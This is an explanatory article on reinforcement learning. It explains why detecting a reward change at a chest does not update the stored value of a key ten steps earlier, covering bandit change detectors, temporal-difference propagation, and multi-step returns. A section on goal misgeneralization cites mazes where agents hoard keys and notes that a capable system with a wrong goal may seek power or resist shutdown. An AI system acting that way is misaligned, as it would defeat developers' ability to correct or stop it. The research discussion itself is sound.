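# Whether detecting a change in reward updates the value of distant subgoals

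## Rewards, values and subgoals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do from numbers that score its behaviour. At each step the agent acts, its environment responds, and the agent receives a score called the reward. Many agents choose by using estimates from past experience of how much each option or situation is worth, rather than working out the best choice afresh at every step.

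Such estimates go out of date when the rewards change. Researchers have methods for detecting a changed reward and discarding the old data, but they built most of them for problems in which every option gives its reward immediately. Many valuable things don't, such as a key, which is worth picking up because of what it opens. If what it opens becomes worthless, picking up the key still gives no immediate reward, just as before. Whether and how the key's estimated value then falls depends on how the agent learns and what it has stored.

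### Reward and value

Each reward comes from a single step. The value of a state or an action is the total future reward that an agent can expect from it, with later rewards possibly counting for less. A state that gives no reward itself can still have a high value because rewards regularly follow it.

The two nearly coincide in the simplest problem of the field, the bandit, which takes its name from the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A bandit is a problem of repeated choice among options, each of which pays at once and leads nowhere else. The value of an option is then just its average reward. An agent can keep one running estimate Q per option and, after each payout R, correct it:

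Q ← Q + α[R − Q]

The term in brackets is the error, which is the difference between the payout the agent received and the payout it expected. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the estimate. If Q is 1, the machine pays 0 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9. The agent can learn everything it needs to know about an option from that option's own payouts.

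In most tasks, unlike bandit tasks, an action also changes what the agent can do next. The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by five components: the states the agent can be in, the actions open to it, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another (the transitions), the rewards, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the present state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state and reward. According to *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a bandit learner has to find the value of each action, while a learner in a Markov decision process has to find the value of an action in a particular state, or of being in that state.

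An episode is one run of the task from start to end, such as one trip through a maze. The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from there on, each shrunk by γ for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the size of the discounting effect. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen, so the agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent would never gain by making a detour for a key. The value of a state is the expected return from it under the agent's policy, which is its way of choosing actions.

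That is the true value, which the agent doesn't have. Instead, the agent uses a stored value, an estimate that it keeps from past learning and doesn't recompute when using it. The definitions above also assume that the rewards follow fixed rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists non-stationarity, meaning rules that shift over time, among the things that can break the assumptions of the whole description. When a reward changes permanently, the stored values may still be excellent estimates for the problem as it was before the change.

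### The temporal-difference update

How does a state that pays nothing get a stored value in the first place? One way is to wait for the end of each episode, add up what came, and average the totals for every state along the route. This is Monte Carlo estimation. The other classic way starts from a fact about returns: the return from now equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next state. The agent has no access to the return from the next state until the episode is over, but it does have an estimate of it in store. So it can correct one estimate by means of the next:

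V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s') − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left and s' is the state it has just entered. V(s) and V(s') are their stored values, r is the reward received between them, γ is the discount factor and α is the step size. The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the agent's new estimate, r + γV(s'), minus its previous estimate, V(s). V(s) goes up if the error is positive, meaning the result was better than the stored value implied, and stays the same if the error is zero. The end of an episode has a value of 0 by definition, since no reward can follow it.

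The temporal-difference rule adds only one term to the bandit rule, γV(s'). The bandit learner corrects its estimate towards a payout it has received, whereas the temporal-difference learner corrects its estimate largely towards another estimate, which may be wrong. Greydanus and Olah (2019) explain the advantage of this in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*. Where two routes through a maze cross, the Monte Carlo average for a state before the crossing uses only the journeys that passed through that state. The temporal-difference update also uses what happened after the crossing on journeys that arrived by the other route. In tasks small enough for a table of values, this usually gives better estimates from the same experience. Greydanus and Olah also note that when the agent groups together situations that don't belong together, as a neural network tends to do early in training, temporal-difference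 learning amplifies the resulting errors and Monte Carlo does not.

### A key, ten steps and a chest

In a simple example of the problem, a key lies ten steps before a chest. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. State n is n steps from the chest, so state 10 is the key and state 1 is the last state before the chest. In each episode, the agent picks up the key, walks through states 9 to 1, and opens the chest, which ends the episode. It repeats this until its stored values are accurate. Then the chest becomes permanently empty.

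With γ = 1, every state from 10 to 1 has a stored value of 1 before the change, since the agent can count on a reward of 1 from any of them. (With γ = 0.9, the key would have a stored value of 0.9⁹, about 0.39, but the argument is the same.) In the first episode with the empty chest, the agent leaves the key, receives 0 and enters state 9, which has a stored value of 1, so the temporal-difference error is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The error is also 0 at states 9 through 2. At state 1, the agent opens the chest and gets 0 instead of 1, and the episode ends, so the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. With α = 0.1, the stored value of state 1 drops to 0.9.

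At the end of that day, the agent has direct evidence that the whole trip is pointless, but the stored value of the key is still exactly 1. The update followed its formula at every step, and the formula gives no change at nine of the ten states. Later episodes will move the error back towards the key, at a speed that depends on α and the distance.

This problem does not arise in a bandit. If a slot machine stops paying, the first empty payout directly updates the estimate for that machine. The key's own reward, however, was 0 when the chest was full and is still 0 now that the chest is empty, so an agent could not detect the change by monitoring that reward.

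### Means and ends

People meet the same situation all the time and mostly handle it without effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky's early post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* opens with someone who wants chocolate, knows that the supermarket has some, and pockets the car keys to drive there. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, the person takes the keys back out. They don't need several disappointing trips to stop valuing the keys as a way to get chocolate.

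Yudkowsky calls the worth of the keys an instrumental value, "desirable strictly conditional on their anticipated consequences". A terminal value is something a person or a machine wants without that condition. He describes an idealised decision-maker that assigns utilities only to outcomes. It gives each action an expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities given that action. In his example, a sister has pneumonia, and her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9, against 0.3 for withholding it. The calculation has no term for liking penicillin, so a change in the belief about what the drug does immediately changes the case for injecting it.

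In that bare scheme, means have no separate value. The decision-maker can assign value to them once it represents how events lead to other events. If state B reliably leads to a desired state C, treating B as good and planning towards it saves effort. Yudkowsky regards this as only a computational convenience. It works only when B does lead to C, and when it doesn't, "you sometimes have to toss away the cached value" and compute the real expected utility. For example, getting into a car is usually a useful step for someone who needs to be in it, but not if they do it by tearing off the door with a steam shovel.

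Reinforcement learning offers a close parallel, in which reward corresponds roughly to utility and value to expected utility. A stored value is then a cached expected utility. But the person with the car keys knows how keys, car, shop and chocolate are connected, and can use that knowledge to recompute the value of the keys. The temporal-difference learner in the corridor has only ten stored numbers. It can discard the number for the key only if something triggers this, and even then it can learn a better one only by walking the corridor again.

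This complicates the distinction between means and ends. In principle, one can test whether an agent wants something for itself by removing the consequence and seeing whether the agent still wants it. ("Wants" here means only that the agent's estimates or training lead it to choose the thing.) But an observer can't distinguish the two cases from behavior on the first morning after the chest becomes empty. An agent that values keys only because it forecasts later reward from them will still pick up the key, since its forecast is out of date, and an agent that wants keys for themselves will pick it up too. The difference shows later, if the first agent's forecast is corrected and it stops collecting keys while the second continues.

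### Why the key's worth matters for AI goals

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment much like the example. The researchers trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests, where each chest used up one key and only opening chests brought reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always scarce. When the researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them and the delay lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The researchers suggest that "collect keys" was easier to learn because keys turn up more often than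 opened chests.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes a similar case. An agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it, unless it has a shield, which absorbs one collision. Shields themselves give no reward. In short training episodes, an agent that always prefers shields to apples does about as well as one that prefers them only while monsters are around. Training therefore does little to favor one goal over the other, even though the agent's experience contains the information that would distinguish them.

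These results don't quite establish that a means has turned into an end. Langosco and colleagues tested their agent in mazes it had not seen in training, so the result shows what the agent had learned by then, but not whether further training would have corrected it. They also acknowledge that some other objective might explain the same behaviour. And the chests in their mazes still gave reward; only the surplus keys had lost their value.

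Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested correction more directly by mixing revealing mazes into training. Ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and revealing ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. Under standard training on randomly drawn mazes, agents kept overvaluing keys until around 10% of the training mazes were revealing, so a smaller share gave too little evidence against hoarding keys to correct them. If returns are scaled so that an agent can lose at most 1 in any maze, and a fraction p of the mazes is revealing, then an agent that plays the ordinary mazes perfectly loses at most p on average, however badly it does in the revealing ones. Training that stops within some margin of the best possible score can therefore settle on such an agent whenever p is no larger than the margin. This argument proves only that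 such a failure is possible, but the experiments support it.

Langosco and colleagues warn that a capable system with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to pursue that goal, and that it may seek power or resist shutdown because these are useful means to a great many ends. Whether a means loses its value when it no longer leads to reward affects how developers can respond. Suppose a system has learned to hold on to some resource because doing so used to lead to reward. A developer can remove the motive by removing the reward if the resource's value to the system depends on that reward. Otherwise, the system will keep holding on to the resource even if the developer changes every reward in the environment.

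### Three questions in one

For the agent with the key, the question has three parts, and an answer to one doesn't settle the others.

A change detector is a statistical test that raises an alarm when a stream of observations seems to have shifted. It could catch the change at the chest within a few episodes, since the reward there drops from 1 to 0. The same detector would never raise an alarm if it monitored the key's own rewards, because those don't change.

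Detecting a change in the chest's reward does not by itself change any stored value, including that of the key ten steps earlier. To update the key's value, the agent must either pass the change back gradually through temporal-difference errors or recalculate the value from knowledge of the route.

Whether finding the chest empty can change the key's worth depends on the form that worth takes. If it is a stored value, it is a prediction of reward, and a missing reward can prove it wrong. If the key has itself come to act as a reward or a fixed preference, its worth is an internalized value. This is not a prediction about the chest, so an empty chest need not reduce it.

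## Detecting a change when each option's reward is seen directly

Suppose a slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. After 1,000 pulls, an agent's estimate of the machine's value is close to 0.8. The owner then resets the machine to pay with probability 0.2. If the agent's estimate is a plain average of all payouts so far, it needs about 1,000 more pulls just to bring the estimate down to 0.5, because new and old payouts count equally.

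Bandit researchers have two main ways to speed this up. The agent can forget at a fixed rate, whether or not anything has changed, or it can keep all its data until a test indicates a change, then discard it and start again.

### Forgetting at a fixed rate

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse a method of each gradual kind, a discounted average and a sliding window. The discounted average gives the latest payout a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight of every earlier payout by a factor λ, slightly below 1, in each round of play:

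estimate = Σ λ^(t−s) x_s ÷ Σ λ^(t−s)

Here t is the present round, x_s is the payout in round s, and both sums run over the rounds in which the agent chose this option. λ shrinks the weight of past rewards, unlike the discount factor γ, which shrinks that of future ones. With λ at 0.98, a payout loses half its weight in about 35 rounds. *NCCL-BOT* (2026), a bandit method for tuning how processors exchange data, notes that the weights can never add up to more than 1/(1−λ). For λ = 0.98 that limit is 50, so the agent's estimate is based on the equivalent of at most 50 payouts, however long it has played. If it pulls the altered machine in every round, its estimate falls below 0.5 after about 35 pulls instead of 1,000.

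With a sliding window, the agent instead averages only the payouts from the last τ rounds. If τ is 50 and the agent pulls in every round, the estimate passes 0.5 after about 25 pulls, and after 50 it includes no payouts from before the change.

The simple bandit update with a constant step size α also reduces the weight of old payouts, multiplying it by 1 − α each time the agent pulls that option and receives a new payout. The discounted average reduces the weight of old payouts in every round, even when the agent chooses another option. While an option goes unchosen, its estimate stays the same because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor, but the total weight behind the estimate falls.

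Garivier and Moulines use that falling weight to decide what to try next. Their agents follow an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, which adds an uncertainty bonus to each option's estimated reward and picks the option with the highest sum. An option's bonus grows as the weight of its data shrinks, so the agent eventually returns to options it has neglected. *ParetoBandit* (2026) applies the same kind of forgetting to routing requests among language models, but warns that with this method, uncertainty about an idle model may grow too slowly when conditions shift.

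In one of Garivier and Moulines's simulations, the probability that one option gave a reward rose from 0.4 to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 at round 5,000, while the best alternative stayed at 0.5. Ordinary UCB, which gives old and new rewards equal weight, found the improved option quickly because it had little data on that option. After round 5,000, it took a very long time to return to the alternative. The two forgetting methods switched quickly both times.

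Forgetting old rewards makes the estimate less accurate when nothing changes. If a machine pays with probability 0.8, an average of its last 50 results has a standard error of about 0.06, even after a million pulls, when an average of all the results would be almost exact. The best discount or window depends on how often the rewards change, which the agent may not know.

### The cumulative-sum test

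*A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2017) gives each option its own change detector, adapted from E. S. Page's 1954 cumulative-sum test (CUSUM). The detector first averages an option's first M payouts to get a baseline. At each later pull, it subtracts the payout and a noise allowance ε from the baseline and adds the result to a running total that can't go below 0. A second total does the same for payouts above the baseline. The detector raises an alarm when either total reaches a threshold h.

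For the slot machine, take a baseline of 0.8 and an allowance of 0.3. The total that tracks falling payouts, S, then follows the rule

S ← max(0, S + 0.5 − x)

where x is the latest payout. Every 0 adds 0.5 to S and every 1 takes 0.5 off. Before the change, four pulls in five pay, so the average step is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and S stays close to 0. After the change, the average step is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. With a threshold of 5, S gets there after about 5/0.3, or 17, pulls. Ten zeros in a row would do it in ten. Liu and colleagues bound the average delay by (h + 1)/(shift − ε), where the shift is the distance from the baseline to the new average, and here that gives 20 pulls. (Their theory assumes shifts of at least 3ε, which this one is not, but the bound itself needs only a shift larger than ε.)

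A run of bad luck could also push S to 5 when the machine's payout rate hasn't changed. With these numbers, that happens on average once in about 2.3 million pulls. Halving the threshold to 2.5 would cut the delay to about 8 pulls but cause a false alarm roughly every 2,300 pulls. The test works so well in practice because the delay grows only in proportion to the threshold, while false alarms become exponentially rarer as the threshold rises.

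Liu and colleagues build a method called CUSUM-UCB on this test. After an alarm, it discards the option's whole history, including the payouts that set off the alarm, but keeps the other options' histories. The reset option now has almost no data, so its uncertainty bonus is large and the agent tries it again soon. Twenty-five pulls later, the agent's estimate is typically within 0.1 of the new value, 0.2.

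Liu and colleagues compared methods by their regret, which is the total reward an agent loses by not always choosing the option that is best at the time. They used Yahoo! records of clicks on news articles. With five articles as the options, the regret of the discounting and sliding-window methods grew in proportion to time for most of the run, while that of CUSUM-UCB grew roughly as time to the power 0.69. With 100 articles, the advantage was smaller and the exponent was 0.85. Liu and colleagues used prior knowledge of the data to set M and ε, so an agent facing an unfamiliar problem might do worse.

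### The likelihood-ratio test

CUSUM needs a baseline and some idea of how large a change to look for. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, avoid both requirements with the generalized likelihood-ratio test. It compares two explanations of an option's n payouts so far. Either the average payout was the same throughout, or it had one value up to some pull s and another value afterwards. The test tries every possible s and computes

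s · kl(m₁, m) + (n − s) · kl(m₂, m)

where m₁ is the average of the first s payouts, m₂ is the average of the rest, and m is the average of them all. The function kl measures how badly one payout probability fits data from another:

kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

It is 0 when x and y are equal and grows as they move apart. The detector raises an alarm if the largest result over all s reaches a threshold. Besson and colleagues recommend a threshold of ln(n^(3/2)/δ) in practice. A smaller δ means fewer false alarms.

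Suppose the slot machine paid on 80 of its first 100 pulls and on only 4 of the next 20. The overall average is 0.7. Splitting the data after pull 100 gives a result of about 13.3, which exceeds the threshold of about 11.8 for δ = 0.01, so the detector raises an alarm. It does this without being given the original payout rate of 0.8 or the possible drop of 0.6. Besson and colleagues prove that, with a somewhat higher threshold, the chance of ever getting a false alarm from an unchanged option is at most δ. The test takes more computation because it checks every earlier pull as a possible moment of change, but they found that checking only some of those pulls hardly affected performance.

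Besson and colleagues also report mistakes in the regret proof for CUSUM-UCB. The proof applies an inequality that holds for a fixed number of observations to a random number of them. This weakens the theoretical guarantee but doesn't affect the click-data results or the arithmetic for a single detector.

Besson and colleagues tried resetting only the option that caused the alarm and resetting every option, and both performed well. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, reset every option. They argue that selective resets should help only if the agent has prior information about which kinds of change are likely.

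Detectors suit rewards that stay constant for long periods and then jump, but it's less obvious that they suit rewards that drift a little in every round. In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared their detector-based method with one that gives recent data more weight, in three kinds of simulated bandit. When the drift was slow, the detector-based method did better, and in one kind of bandit the weighting method had 7.3 times the regret of the detector-based method. Slow drift looks like no change over a short stretch, so the agent could keep using its data until the accumulated shift was large enough to justify a restart. With faster drift, the weighting method did better in two of the three kinds.

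### Why one alarm is enough

The detector on the slot machine monitors payouts, and the machine's value is the average of those payouts, so a change in value shifts the monitored average by the same amount. When the alarm goes off, the agent doesn't need to know the size or direction of the change. It can discard the old payouts and estimate the new value by averaging the new ones. This calculation uses no other estimates that could still contain old errors.

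All this assumes that the agent keeps playing the machine whose reward changes. The agent will find out if its preferred machine gets worse, because it plays that machine all the time. But it gets no data from a machine it has given up on, so it can't detect when that machine gets better.

Good bandit methods make this worse, since they do well by rarely trying poor options. Huang and colleagues note that the number of times UCB pulls a poor option grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. Garivier and Moulines prove, roughly, that if a method has regret R over T rounds when nothing changes, its regret is at least a constant times T/R in some problem with just two changes. To construct that problem, they take an option the agent rarely tries and make it the best one for a while. The agent sees almost the same rewards as before, so it behaves almost the same way. For ordinary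 UCB, R grows like log T, so its regret in the changed problem is at least of order T/log T, which is close to losing a fixed amount in every round.

### Forced sampling

The usual remedy is to make the agent occasionally try every option, however bad it looks. In CUSUM-UCB, the agent ignores its estimates with a small probability α and picks one of the K options at random. (Here α is a sampling rate, not a step size.) Besson and colleagues instead have the agent try all the options in turn at regular intervals.

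With forced sampling, detecting a change in a neglected option takes many more rounds than pulls of that option. Suppose there are ten options and the agent samples at random in 10% of rounds. A neglected option then gets one forced pull per 100 rounds on average. If its payout probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the CUSUM total for rising payouts takes about 17 pulls to reach 5, just as in the falling case, or about 1,700 rounds. The agent could shorten the wait by sampling more often, but most forced pulls go to options that really are bad.

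Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024), in *Diminishing Exploration*, make forced pulls less frequent the longer the agent goes without an alarm. The gaps between rounds of forced pulls grow roughly with the square root of the time since the last alarm, and each new alarm restarts the schedule. The agent doesn't need to know in advance how many changes to expect.

An agent can also choose its forced pulls more carefully. In simulations by Gerogiannis and colleagues, the payouts of 100 options all depended on the same ten hidden numbers, so a detector could catch any change by monitoring ten well-chosen options. When the agent sampled these in a fixed order over 50,000 rounds, it detected an average of 5.1 out of 9.3 changes, with an average delay of 1,624 rounds. Under a second rule, which gave extra samples to options whose payouts already showed signs of a change, it detected 6.3 changes with an average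 delay of 1,030 rounds. Total regret was nearly the same under both rules in these runs, though over a million rounds the second rule reduced it by about 13%. Even with the second rule, the agent missed about a third of the changes in the shorter runs. More samples could still have revealed any change the agent missed, because the payouts of the changed option really are different.

### The same detector on the key

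More samples don't help detect the change at the key, ten steps before the chest, because picking up the key gives a reward of 0 whether the chest is full or empty.

To run the CUSUM test on these payouts, the agent must set the baseline to the key's own average, which is 0. The rule with 0.5 in it came from a baseline of 0.8, so on a stream of zeros it would raise an alarm every ten pickups, whether the chest was full or empty. With a baseline of 0 and an allowance of 0.3, each pickup changes both running totals by 0 − 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, but neither can go below 0, so both stay at 0. The likelihood-ratio test never raises an alarm either. Wherever it splits the data, the averages before and after the split are 0, so its result is 0, while the threshold is positive and rises with the number of pickups. A discounted average or a sliding window of the key's payouts is also 0 before and after the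 change.

A more sensitive test would not help either, because a detector can only distinguish two situations if they produce data with different probabilities. The key's payouts are certain to be 0 in both situations, so forcing the agent to pick up the key a thousand more times would just add a thousand zeros. The detector is correct to find no change in the key's reward, since only the key's value has changed.

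Unlike a bandit option, whose value is all immediate reward, the key always has an immediate reward of 0, so all of its value comes from the states that follow.

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) presents a method for problems with many steps that keeps reward and value separate. Each reward history its detector monitors contains only the immediate reward for one action, in one state, at one step. The method also monitors where actions lead and uses special probing episodes to collect the data. The key's reward history would contain only zeros, whatever happened to the chest.

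The table compares the three cases, with γ = 1, an allowance of 0.3 and a threshold of 5.

| Action | Average reward, before → after | True value, before → after | CUSUM alarm on the action's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the slot machine's lever | 0.8 → 0.2 | 0.8 → 0.2 | after about 17 pulls |
| Opening the chest | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | after 8 openings |
| Picking up the key | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | never |

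At the chest, the detector works as well as it does in any bandit. The baseline is 1, each empty opening adds 0.7 to the running total, and the eighth takes it past 5. If the agent then discards its old data on the chest and opens it a few more times, its estimate for opening the chest will be correct. But the key's stored value doesn't change. An agent that treated picking up the key as a bandit option would store the key's average reward, which is 0, so it would never have had a reason to pick up the key, even when the chest was full.

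## How a change in reward travels back to earlier steps

When the detector at the chest raises its alarm after eight empty openings, the key's stored value is still exactly 1. Ordinary temporal-difference updates will eventually lower it if the agent keeps walking the corridor. But as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025) notes, one-step errors carry information about reward back through the stored values only one step at a time. We can calculate exactly how long this takes in the corridor.

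### A formula for the delay

As before, there is no discounting, and the agent updates each state's value when it leaves that state. Let A(i, k) be the share of the change in reward that is reflected in the stored value of state i after k empty episodes. That stored value is 1 − A(i, k), so A rises from 0 to 1 as the value falls from 1 to 0.

When the agent leaves state i, it has not yet updated state i − 1 in that episode. It therefore moves the value of state i a fraction α of the way towards the value that state i − 1 had after the previous episode:

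A(i, k) = (1 − α) · A(i, k − 1) + α · A(i − 1, k − 1)

At the start, A(i, 0) = 0 for all ten states. The empty chest acts as state 0, which absorbed the whole change immediately, so A(0, k) = 1.

The solution comes from a short derivation made here, not from a published paper. Imagine a coin that lands heads with probability α, tossed once per episode, and let H(k) be the number of heads in k tosses. H(k) has a binomial distribution with parameters k and α, and

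A(i, k) = P(H(k) ≥ i)

We can prove this by looking at the last toss. There are two ways to have at least i heads after k tosses. Either the last toss was tails and the first k − 1 tosses gave at least i heads, or the last toss was heads and the first k − 1 gave at least i − 1. The first case has probability (1 − α) · P(H(k − 1) ≥ i) and the second has probability α · P(H(k − 1) ≥ i − 1). Adding these gives the same recursion as the one for A. The starting values also match, because zero tosses give no heads and any number of tosses gives at least zero. The recursion and the starting values determine all later values, so the two quantities are equal.

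The corridor is deterministic, and the coin is only a device for solving the recursion, but it makes the delay easy to work out. Getting i heads takes i/α tosses on average, so with α = 0.1 the correction takes about ten episodes to move back one state. The value of state 1 passes the halfway point of its change after 7 episodes, state 2 after 17, state 5 after 47 and the key after 97. After 50 empty chests, the stored value of state 1 is 0.005, while that of the key is still 0.975. The key's value takes 140 episodes to complete 90% of its change.

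### The error at the key

The formula also gives the temporal-difference error at each state. In episode k + 1, the error at state i is the stored value of state i − 1 minus that of state i, which equals −P(H(k) = i − 1). At state 1, the error starts at −1 and shrinks by 10% with each episode.

At the key, the error is 0 for the first nine episodes and one billionth of the change in episode 10. It peaks at about 14% of the change in episodes 90 and 91, and stays above half that peak from episode 62 to episode 128. The CUSUM test from the slot machine example, with its noise allowance of 0.3, would never detect this error. A smaller allowance could detect it, but would also let through more of the random variation in a noisier environment. The signal at the key is therefore weak, spread over dozens of episodes, and much later than the clear signal at the chest.

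The rest of the error comes from the other states. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that on a deterministic chain with a known value at the end, the error in any stored value equals, up to sign, the sum of the one-step errors from that state onwards. After 50 empty episodes, the key's value is too high by 0.975. The one-step error at the key accounts for only 0.033 of that, and the largest one-step error, at state 6, accounts for 0.185. The average squared one-step error over the ten states is only 0.013, so an engineer who looked only at that number might think the values were nearly right. Xu and colleagues warn that, in training generally, a small temporal-difference loss does not guarantee accurate values at the start of a long task.

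### What the agent can do after an alarm

Suppose the agent detects the change at the chest immediately. It could erase its whole table of values, but this would also discard values that the change didn't affect. Or it could apply the bandit remedy and reset only the value that the alarm concerns, setting state 1 to 0. The drop in value then starts from state 1 instead of the chest, so it has nine states to travel to the key instead of ten. This shortens the time for the key's value to get halfway to its new level by ten episodes, from 97 to 87.

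Raising the step size helps much more. With α = 0.5 at every state, the coin lands heads half the time, and the key's value is halfway to its new level after 19 episodes. But each stored value then depends mostly on the last few episodes, so it fluctuates more when rewards are noisy.

The agent could also change the order of its updates. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes waiting until the episode ends and then updating from the last state back to the first, so that each update uses the neighbouring state's new value. A single empty episode would then correct the whole corridor if α were 1, but with α = 0.1 the key's value still takes 88 episodes to get halfway. In the first episode it changes by only one ten-billionth, because each of the ten states passes on a tenth of the correction it receives.

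The quickest remedy in the corridor is to stop updating each state from its neighbour's value. Under Monte Carlo learning, the agent updates every state on the route towards the full return, which is 0 once the chest is empty. Each stored value therefore loses a tenth of its remaining error in every episode, regardless of its distance from the chest, and all ten states, including the key, are halfway to 0 after 7 episodes.

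### Multi-step returns and eligibility traces

N-step returns lie between the one-step update and the full return. An n-step return adds the next n rewards to the stored value of the state reached after them. With n = 5, the key's update uses the value of state 5, and state 5's update uses the chest's reward. The correction reaches the key after two heads of the coin instead of ten, so it takes 17 episodes.

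The agent can also average n-step returns of every length. The λ-return gives the n-step return a weight of (1 − λ)λ^(n−1), where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 it is the one-step target, and at λ = 1 it is the full return. To use it directly, the agent would have to wait for the later rewards. Eligibility traces produce the same result in the corridor without the wait. Each state has a trace e(s), a number recording how recently the agent visited it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the rule: at every step, the agent multiplies all traces by γλ and adds 1 to the trace of the present state. It then uses each new temporal-difference error δ to correct every state, in proportion to its trace:

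V(s) ← V(s) + α δ e(s)

In the first empty episode, the error is 0 until the agent opens the chest, when it is −1. By then the key's trace has been multiplied by λ nine times. With λ = 0.9 the trace is 0.9⁹, or 0.39, so the key's value drops by 0.039 in that episode. With λ = 0.5 the trace is 0.002 and the key's value hardly changes.

The coin argument also applies to traces. Each head moves the correction back one state, and the correction then continues through each further state with probability λ. With α = 0.1, the key's value gets halfway to its new level after 51 episodes when λ = 0.5 and after 15 when λ = 0.9.

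### Why longer returns are noisier

Full returns have worked better in the corridor so far because its rewards have no noise. In most tasks, the rewards or the agent's route vary from one episode to the next, and a return computed from a step far from the reward includes all the variation along the way.

Daley, White and Machado (2024), in *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning*, model this by treating an n-step return as the present stored value plus n temporal-difference errors. If each error has variance κ and any two have correlation ρ, then without discounting the variance of the return is

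κ[(1 − ρ)n + ρn²]

The variance of an n-step return grows in proportion to n if the errors are uncorrelated and with the square of n if they are perfectly correlated. A ten-step return therefore has between 10 and 100 times the variance of a one-step return. Real tasks don't have such uniform errors, but Daley and colleagues found that measured variances were consistent with these bounds. They also point out that one can contrive exceptions. For example, if every reward is 0 and the stored values are random numbers, the full return has no variance but the one-step target does. The corridor with the empty chest is close to this case.

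To make the comparison fairer, suppose each of the ten steps also gives an extra reward of 0.5 or −0.5 at random. The true values stay the same, and the stored values change as before on average, but each now fluctuates around that average. The table gives the standard deviation of the key's value after long training, calculated from the same update rules.

| Method | Episodes until the key is halfway | Random spread of the key's value |
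|---|---|---|
| One-step updates, α = 0.1 | 97 | 0.22 |
| The same, after resetting state 1 | 87 | 0.22 |
| One-step updates, α = 0.5 | 19 | 0.56 |
| Five-step returns, α = 0.1 | 17 | 0.31 |
| Full returns, α = 0.1 | 7 | 0.36 |

Raising the step size looks like a poor choice here, since full returns with the old step size are both faster and less noisy. With full returns, an agent could even lower α to about 0.036, which would give it the same spread as the original one-step agent, and the key's value would still get halfway to its new level in 19 episodes.

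The corridor has only one route, so the agent can't combine what it learned on different journeys, which puts one-step learning at a disadvantage. Full returns also get noisier over longer distances. With the same noise at each step, the return from a key 1,000 steps away would have a standard deviation of about 16, while the chest's reward changes by only 1.

Kearns and Singh, in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, prove upper bounds on the error that express this trade-off. Under these bounds, longer returns shrink the error faster but leave a larger error in the end, so the best plan is to start with long returns and shorten them as the stored values improve. On a ring of five states, this plan beat every fixed length they tried. Their analysis covers learning from scratch in an unchanging task, but the bounds hold whatever made the initial values wrong. An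 agent that detects a change in reward could therefore use long returns for a while and then go back to short ones.

Aggressive settings can also fail. In *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves for Temporal Difference Learning*, Singh and Dayan calculate exact learning curves for tasks that, like the original corridor, give a reward only at the end. In a random walk over 19 states, they found combinations of α and λ for which the average estimate converged to the true value while the variance grew without limit. An agent with those settings would be right on average over many training runs but could be badly wrong in any one of them.

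### Returns from old behaviour

A long return also depends on everything the agent did along the way. If the agent picks up the key but never reaches the chest, the full return is 0 even when the chest holds a reward. That 0 is a fair sample of the return from the agent's current behaviour, but it underestimates the key's value to an agent that goes straight to the chest.

This matters most when an agent learns from recorded data, which often includes bad actions. Xu and colleagues show that each bad action inside a multi-step return lowers the estimate, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove the bias. One-step updates avoid this bias but become unreliable over long distances, and *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports that adjusting the training settings did not fix this. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) found that one-step learning solved none of the five tasks in the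 longest maze of a standard benchmark. Multi-step learning improved as the number of steps increased to four, then got worse. The paper's method, which adds penalties when distant value estimates contradict each other, succeeded in 75.7% of attempts.

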